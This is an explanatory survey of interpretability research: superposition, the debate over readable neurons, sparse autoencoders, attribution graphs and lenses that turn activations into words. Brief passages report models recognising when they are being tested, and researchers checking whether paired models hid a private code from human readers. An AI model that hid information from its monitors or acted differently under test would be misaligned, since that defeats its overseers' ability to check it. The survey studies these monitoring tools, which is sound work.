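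Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that the short training code of a language model is not a counterexample to the theorem, because people care about how the model performs after training, when it can pick up new patterns from its prompt. At that stage, the learner is the code together with all the weights, and it is highly complex, as the theorem would suggest.

However, the theorem can account for very little of that complexity. A program of a few thousand bits can run a modern cipher, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A language model almost certainly cannot learn to predict that output from a prompt. Since the model cannot learn every sequence that a program of that length can generate, the theorem does not require the model itself to be longer than a few thousand bits. The other billions of bits must be there for the reason Byrnes gives, that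 there is a great deal to know about the world.

### Long is not the same as illegible

A long text can be readable if answering one question requires reading only a small part of it. Someone with a question about tires can read an encyclopedia's article on tires and perhaps two or three others. If someone shuffled all the encyclopedia's letters according to a secret rule, it would be just as long, but nobody could find the article, let alone read it. Byrnes's dilemma, the storage calculation and Legg's theorem all concern length, so they do not show that what a model has learned must be like the shuffled encyclopedia.

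A defender of the subject-matter explanation can reply that people can read an encyclopedia only because they already know so much. The article on tires does not explain how to recognise one that is half hidden behind a hedge. People do this easily by combining many weak clues, but they cannot write down how. A machine that recognises tires must contain the procedure. Similarly, a language model has to estimate how likely the word "however" is to come next in any possible passage, and no encyclopedia lists those probabilities. Knowledge of this kind may not divide into short articles.

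This reply is plausible for perception and style, but less so for facts such as the capital of Peru or procedures such as long division, which people have written down clearly for centuries. The subject matter may explain why some parts of a model are hard to read, but not why nearly all of them are.

### Building the readable version directly

If interpretability can succeed, people can translate what a network does into terms they understand. A complete translation would be a readable system that does the same job, and perhaps developers could have built that system instead.

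Even when a network can be translated into another form, people might not have been able to find that form without the network. For example, many networks can be rewritten exactly as decision trees, although the trees may be enormous, and a method that grew trees from data might never arrive at the same ones. Chess gives some support to each side, since hand-written programs such as Deep Blue played very well before learned programs such as AlphaZero overtook them.

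In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, proposes to build a readable model of the world written in symbols. Reading it would be like getting to know a "vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. Ruthenis accepts that searching through symbolic descriptions is a bad way to learn, and blames this for the failure of earlier symbolic systems. The proposed process could learn in some other way, as long as its final output was symbolic.

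Ruthenis offers human understanding as proof that a readable world model is possible. People can think about something as complicated as the body because they divide it into organs, tissues and cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. But this shows only that people can partly read their own world models. Neuroscientists cannot read those models from people's brains, and people cannot say how they recognise a face. Ruthenis allows that some human knowledge may be open only to intuition, and would be satisfied with a world model that people understood as well as their own.

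The plan also relies on compression. The shortest description of the world would state shared properties only once, so the general properties of tires would not be repeated for every car. Ruthenis suggests measuring the description's length in a language people can read, such as Python. Using an opaque network to describe something would then make the description long, because each of the network's weights would add to the length.

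Wyeth draws nearly the opposite conclusion from compression. A perfectly compressed file looks like noise, since any remaining pattern would allow further compression. Wyeth therefore expects that a short algorithm for intelligence would learn and modify itself until it, too, looked like noise. But a compressed encyclopedia also looks like noise until someone unpacks it, so a file can look like noise and still have readable contents. Still, the shortest version of a program may be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce some of the most cryptic programs. Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind but thinks practical adjustments could reduce it.

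A commenter on *Research Agenda* objected that the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the automatic search for programs that fit a set of data. Researchers in that field have long used neural networks and hierarchical descriptions. Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years, but had hardly started on one of the three main subproblems. For now, the proposal gives reason to doubt the subject-matter explanation but is not a counterexample to it.

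### Readable search with an unreadable judge

Even if the knowledge in a system is unreadable, the procedure that uses it to make decisions might be short and clear. Researchers hoped for this when they pictured systems with separate parts for goals and beliefs. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, comes close to this design. It searches through possible continuations of the game, and a neural network estimates how promising the resulting positions are.

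Any Go player can follow AlphaGo's search, because it consists of ordinary moves: Black plays here, White answers there, Black captures two stones. But AlphaGo might choose one line over another because its network rates the first line's final position at 0.62 and the other's at 0.55. Much of AlphaGo's skill is in these ratings, which depend on what the network learned from a huge number of games, and nobody can trace them back to particular reasons.

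Developers could have AlphaGo display a few continuations that agree with the network's rating. A Go player might find them convincing, but they would have been selected to fit a rating the network had already given. If the player refuted one, the rating might not change. Developers could also make more of each decision readable by relying more on search and less on the network, but AlphaGo would then play worse.

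The design does make AlphaGo's goal clear, since the rules of Go define what counts as a win. Wyeth doubts that a simple algorithm would be as helpful in general. A language model's training objective is also simple, yet the trained model may pursue something else. Developers can compare the Go network's ratings with the results of finished games, but a system that makes plans in the wider world may have no final score for such a comparison.

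## How neurons store concepts, and the dispute over superposition

Researchers first studied what a network had learned by examining its neurons one at a time. Some neurons clearly responded to one kind of thing, like the car detector that Amodei describes. Others, called polysemantic neurons, responded to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

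Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. A connection from wheel neurons to a car neuron is easy to understand. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a circuit is much harder to piece together when its neurons are best described by lists of unrelated concepts. For example, a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron does not show whether the later neuron uses information about cats, cars or both.

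### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. The network could represent each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons, instead of using a separate neuron for each.

A layer of 4,096 neurons can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically have an overlap of about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If each direction represents a feature, the overlap is how strongly one feature seems to be present when only the other is present.

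Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths. W is a grid of weights that turns x into a shorter list, and Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, which expands the short list again. The network then adds a number called a bias, b, to each result, and ReLU turns any negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and x.

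In one experiment, a network had to represent five equally important features using only two numbers. Each feature was absent from 95% of the inputs and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The best network gave each feature a direction, with the five directions spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two, which are 144° away.

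Suppose only feature 1 is present, at full strength. ReLU removes the negative overlaps, so they do no harm, but without a bias the two neighbours wrongly come out at 0.31. The trained networks reduced this error with a slightly negative bias, and made the directions a little longer to compensate. For example, one could set the bias to −0.2 and lengthen the directions by about 10%, which multiplies every overlap by 1.2:

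| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap with feature 1 | Output without bias | Output with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 − 0.2 = 0.17 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

If feature 1 is present at half strength, its output is 0.4 and the other outputs are zero. These settings cut the squared error, averaged over all strengths, by about 70%.

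The scheme gives wrong values when several features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, they nearly cancel, and each comes out at 0.03. Feature 2, which lies between them, comes out at 0.54 even though it is absent. But when each feature is present only 5% of the time, two or more appear together in only 2% of inputs, so these mistakes add little to the average error. If each were present half the time, this would happen in 81% of inputs. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on features of unequal importance that were always present, it represented the two most important and dropped the other three.

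Suppose a researcher looks at only one of the two middle numbers, the one along feature 1's direction. In the version without the longer directions, a reading of 0.31 could mean that feature 2 is present, or feature 5, or feature 1 at about a third of its full strength, so the number is polysemantic. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, two neurons could store two features along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

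### Why researchers turned away from neurons

If superposition causes polysemanticity, features that share a neuron mostly do so by accident, because many other arrangements would have worked almost as well. Whatever cats and cars have in common would then not explain why one neuron responds to both.

Researchers therefore looked for the directions instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers, where researchers already knew of many neurons that detect curves. The method found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic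 neurons into features with a single meaning.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this approach. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had worked with Olah on the 2020 paper that made the standard examples famous. Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that they both misread those examples and that researchers can study neurons directly.

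The researchers had used images designed to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, much as training adjusts weights to lower the error. But the program can raise the activation in unintended ways. Gao Yunyi (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that InceptionV1's training pictures included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images, and people mistook the neuron for an animal detector.

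Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's value. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. The team concluded that the neuron detects V shapes.

Unlike "cats or cars", the new description also fits fireboats and accounts for what inhibits the neuron. These further matches address the worry that a clever enough person could find something in common between any two things.

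The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car feature there in superposition, for later neurons to retrieve. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Gao, the team traced the circuit, cut its connections one at a time, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind that the superposition interpretation required.

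### A cleaner InceptionV1

Almost all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed unreadable, and reinterpreting two examples does not explain why. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow. Designers have since changed deep networks so that the later layers learn better. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

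Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used coarser concepts. A small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition would suggest instead that a smaller network packs more unrelated things into each neuron.

Superposition may still happen in vision models. Examining individual neurons had not revealed the missing curve detectors, even though they were in the early layers, which researchers had thought were the clean part of the network.

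Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to respond to new things related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last have nothing obvious in common. The original InceptionV1 design still has messy deep layers when retrained, and its least legible neurons also seem to expand into related concepts.

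Under recursive generalization, the things a neuron responds to are related, so studying them can reveal how the neuron came to respond to all of them. But in the finished network, a strong activation could still mean "iy" or "do it yourself", and the neuron's history does not show which one applies to a given text.

### Counting readable neurons in language models

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

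Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gave very different results. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own job. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and estimates that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
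- about 2–4% are not yet understood

The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in the models, the tools and the criteria, so it does not measure progress in any one of them. Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Because one tool analyzed only earlier words, it listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, which was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

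*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, has firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feed-forward networks (experts) in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 2.9%, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.7.

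Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than its others. One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

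AI agents then described the neurons in English, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions could be used to predict the neurons' activity. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

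Researchers outside Goodfire have found related evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron simultaneously contributed two unrelated concepts at most about 1% of the time.

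### What the critics dispute

Researchers disagreed about the essay's importance. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, in which one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside leading models that people understand at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability.

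All three commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer part of Potts's complaint but not Hilton's. Cammarata's figure counts individual neurons, while Hilton's is about the whole model, so a researcher could recognise the main function of 90% of the neurons and still understand very little of how the model works. Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that the findings do not solve the whole problem, and that nobody yet knows how important it is to study neurons in combination.

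Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, so independent tests are especially useful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks in which OpenAI considered buying or partnering with the company, and reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran one on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token if the loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000.

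The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when its shared experts are counted. Each layer has one, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting these experts raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%.

Another objection concerns the texts researchers use for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters argues that people want interpretability mostly for surprising behaviour, so the descriptions need to hold for unusual inputs. He or she proposes testing with gibberish, tokens known to cause strange responses, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

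The 95% figure illustrates the problem. A passage that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to tell from random text, because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado. Predicting which passages about Colorado fail to activate the neuron, or which odd strings of symbols activate it, would be harder. The texts that agents wrote to activate neurons go beyond the data, but they test only what a description already covers, so they would not reveal a trigger that nobody had thought of.

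### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition might also be real but occur outside the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) believes that well-trained transformers with no capacity to spare use something like it in the residual stream, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward networks (MLPs).

Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. For example, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which write to a residual stream only 5,376 numbers wide. If each neuron adds different information, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer working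 parts in the feed-forward networks than there are neurons.

This fits the toy model, whose two middle numbers do not pass through ReLU or any similar function and so resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for units that do pass through such a function, because it makes the network more likely to align features with individual units. But they also trained small networks that computed absolute values in superposition, so neurons can work this way in at least some cases. If Linsefors is right about large models, Cammarata could be right that neurons are readable, even though the residual stream that connects them holds features in superposition.

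### From labelled neurons to an explanation

A label such as "adds John" describes one neuron's contribution, but doesn't explain how the model identified the question as being about a Gospel or why it answered "John" rather than "Luke". The answer also depends on attention and many other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

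If 286,000 neurons matter for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, they form about 40 billion pairs in which a neuron in an earlier layer could affect one in a later layer. In most of these pairs the effect is probably small, but researchers have to find the exceptions.

Reading the weights is not a reliable way to find out which neurons influence each other. To see whether an early neuron influences a later one, a researcher can multiply the direction in which the first writes to the residual stream by the direction from which the second reads. When the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, the result can be large even for unrelated neurons, just as neighbouring features in the pentagon overlap by 0.31. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they do not help the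 model. They argue that these weights make a computation hard to read even when every part is interpretable, because parts that are never active together can still have a strong connection.

The combined effect of two directions can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found directions that each steered a language model towards one task when added to its activations. Adding two of them together steered the model towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt also found a single direction that steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on the amount added. These results challenge the superposition hypothesis's assumption that each feature has its own direction. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for these directions, so the model may not normally use them. Hewitt replies that nobody has given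 a clear reason to regard directions found by other methods as more natural.

### Consequences for the three explanations

The toy model suggests that superposition is caused by a shortage of space rather than by gradient descent. The pentagon is the arrangement with the lowest error, and gradient descent had trouble finding it, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result. A different training method that reached the same low error with just two numbers would arrive at the same overlapping directions. This fits the subject-matter explanation better than the training-method explanation.

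If Cammarata is right, gradient descent produced neurons with recognisable functions although training did not reward this, which is a more direct problem for the training-method explanation. The retrained InceptionV1 had the same training data and size as the original but a different architecture, so some of what made the original hard to interpret must have come from its design. Yudkowsky could still answer that nobody chose what the neurons would do, so developers have no more control over a model's inner properties than before.

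The neuron studies give the most support to the tools explanation, since newer methods can interpret neurons that older ones could not. Gao reports that even the original InceptionV1 is much easier to interpret with the new tools. For language models, it is less clear how much of the improvement in interpretability comes from better tools and how much from changes in the models. Auditing 2023 models with 2026 methods would help separate the two.

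The subject-matter explanation remains viable even if nearly every neuron is readable. At 20 words for each of a neuron's two poles, describing the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 53 million words, more than the printed Encyclopaedia Britannica contains. inneratom-ai's results also suggest that as models grow and learn more, a reader has to consult more of these descriptions to account for each token.

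## What interpretability tools can read in large models

Besides labelling neurons, researchers have built tools that describe the activations at one point in a model, trace a computation through many layers, or decompose the weights. All these methods turn a large set of numbers into something a person can read, but lose some information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its first half, the encoder, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from that list. If x is the activations, f the feature strengths and x̂ the rebuilt activations, the standard version is:

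encoder: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The second part penalises the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could read the result.

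An autoencoder could separate the five features that share two numbers in the pentagon described earlier. Suppose the encoder multiplies the activations' overlap with each feature's direction by 1.45 and adds a bias of −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, its entry in the list is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The entries for its two neighbours are 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is almost exactly 0, and ReLU sets the negative entries for the other two to 0, so the list shows only feature 1. But if feature 1 is present at half strength, its entry is 0.28 instead of 0.5, and below a strength of about 0.31 its entry is 0.

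The features come without names, so researchers work out what each one represents by looking at the texts that activate it, which takes too long when there are millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write the explanations, and it presents five ways to score them.

To measure what an autoencoder misses, researchers can put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field did not realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers report the loss on a linear scale. Such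 a scale treats equal increases as equally bad, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's predictions take the most computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed right, but that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power accurately.

Larger autoencoders did not remove the error. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the error "shows no signs of going away". When researchers enlarge an autoencoder, it picks up concepts that were part of the smaller one's error, so at least some of that error was meaningful.

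The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those weights. In one comparison, on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them appeared in both. Two teams could therefore each label every feature correctly and still produce largely different accounts of the same network.

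Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more consistent than a newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

### Tracing one answer

Autoencoder features show what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not the steps that produced that representation. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show those steps for one prompt at a time. Given a prompt and the token the model produced next, the method draws a diagram of features, with arrows showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to that token.

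To make such graphs, the researchers first train a stand-in for the model's feed-forward networks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward networks will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding its own input. For the chosen prompt, they then hold the attention pattern fixed and add a correction wherever the stand-in is wrong. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 contributes 1 through a connection with a weight of 0.5.

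*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example the model has to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answers "Austin", and the graph shows these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that push the model towards naming a capital city.
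3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together activate features that push the model towards "Austin".
4. A weaker connection also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, skipping Texas.

The graph suggests that the model mostly combined two facts rather than recalling a memorised answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also produced the matching capitals, though the researchers had to inject some of them more strongly. The graph would be unlikely to predict these changes if it only looked convincing.

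The graph leaves out much of the computation. Because the researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to some words and not others. The corrections have no interpretation. The researchers also remove the weaker connections and sort related features by hand into groups such as "Texas".

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, notes that the method also works on other models but again explains only a minority of prompts. The Dallas prompt is one short sentence with a one-word answer, but when a model writes software for several hours, choosing each token partly at random and reacting to the results of its own commands,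 a single graph covers only one of many thousands of steps.

### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq later helped develop a different approach, parameter decomposition, which starts from the weights instead of the activations. Goodfire's VPD is a recent method of this kind. These methods rewrite a grid of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

Each part measures how strongly its input points in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u. For example, one part might read a direction for Colorado and write a direction for Denver. Researchers train the parts to add up to the original weights, with only a few parts mattering for any one input. They then check that removing the others leaves the output almost unchanged.

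The parts add up to the model's weights, so researchers who use them study the model itself rather than a stand-in. A description of a computation that uses only the few parts that seem to matter is still incomplete, since the rest may have small effects. A part that seems unimportant may also matter for some kind of text the researchers never tried.

### The Jacobian lens

Other tools turn activations directly into words. The oldest is the logit lens. As *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* explains, it applies the model's final multiplication to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. The result is usually gibberish in early layers, because the model does not yet represent information in the form the last layer uses.

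In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how each number in the last layer's residual stream changes with each number in an earlier layer's. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the table has about 16.8 million entries. If h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and U is the model's final multiplication, then:

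J = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ change in h)

token scores = U × normalise(J × h)

Normalising rescales the numbers, as the model does before its final multiplication. The researchers average the slopes over 1,000 prompts, and over the current position in the text and all later ones. Suppose pushing the activations in a certain direction raises the score for "Texas" by 2 in each of three contexts, but raises the score for "Austin" by 3 in one context and by 0 in the other two. The averages are 2 and 1, so the lens ranks "Texas" higher. Averaging highlights words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later, and gives less weight to effects specific to one context.

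The lens outputs a ranked list of words for each layer and position. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. In its middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. When the model processed the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed the protein's biological function.

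These words cover only a small part of what goes on in the model. The paper reports that most of the model's features lie outside the directions the lens reads. When those directions are suppressed, the model can still write fluently and do a good deal of automatic inference, but it does poorly at more complex reasoning. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic lens also has entries only for single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several tokens to express.

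Some of the noise comes from averaging in wildly inaccurate slopes from a few positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens also calculates the slopes in a way that works better in early layers, and filters out meaningless tokens. In tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

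*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls the evidence compelling and expects the lens to have limited practical uses, such as suggesting explanations for strange behaviour. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on that model. GPT-2, from 2019, is tiny by current standards, so it may have less of this structure.

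### Explanations in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into several paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers cannot check a description directly. They count it as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it:

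loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from the description‖²

share of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (loss from always guessing the average activation)

The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text. After this, the descriptions explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations at the layer in question. Further training raised this to 60–80%, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

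*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same in the larger Claude Opus 4.6, where the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's residual stream. About half the time the model changed its rhyme as intended, sometimes with odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

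The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

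They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code, hiding information in the wording that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

A reader can check the verbalizer's statements about the text against the text itself, but has no similar check for statements about what the model was planning. The verbalizer is itself a large language model that nobody can fully interpret, and it may describe what a model would probably be thinking instead of what the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways.

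For example, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the calculator and later looked back at its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the calculator's result.

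### DeepMind changes direction

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but later regretted this because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. A lower error did not show what the autoencoder could be used for.

In March 2025 the team published largely negative results from practical tests of autoencoders. It had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes using a few readable autoencoder features generally did no better on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes using the raw activations, though the researchers had expected them to. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. The team still found them useful for discovering things that nobody had thought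 to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a person. But when researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting examples of it and training a probe worked better.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in December 2025. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of solving specific safety problems, starting with the simplest methods. It gave three main reasons:

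- newer models show more behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested
- complete reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, both at DeepMind and elsewhere
- most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools

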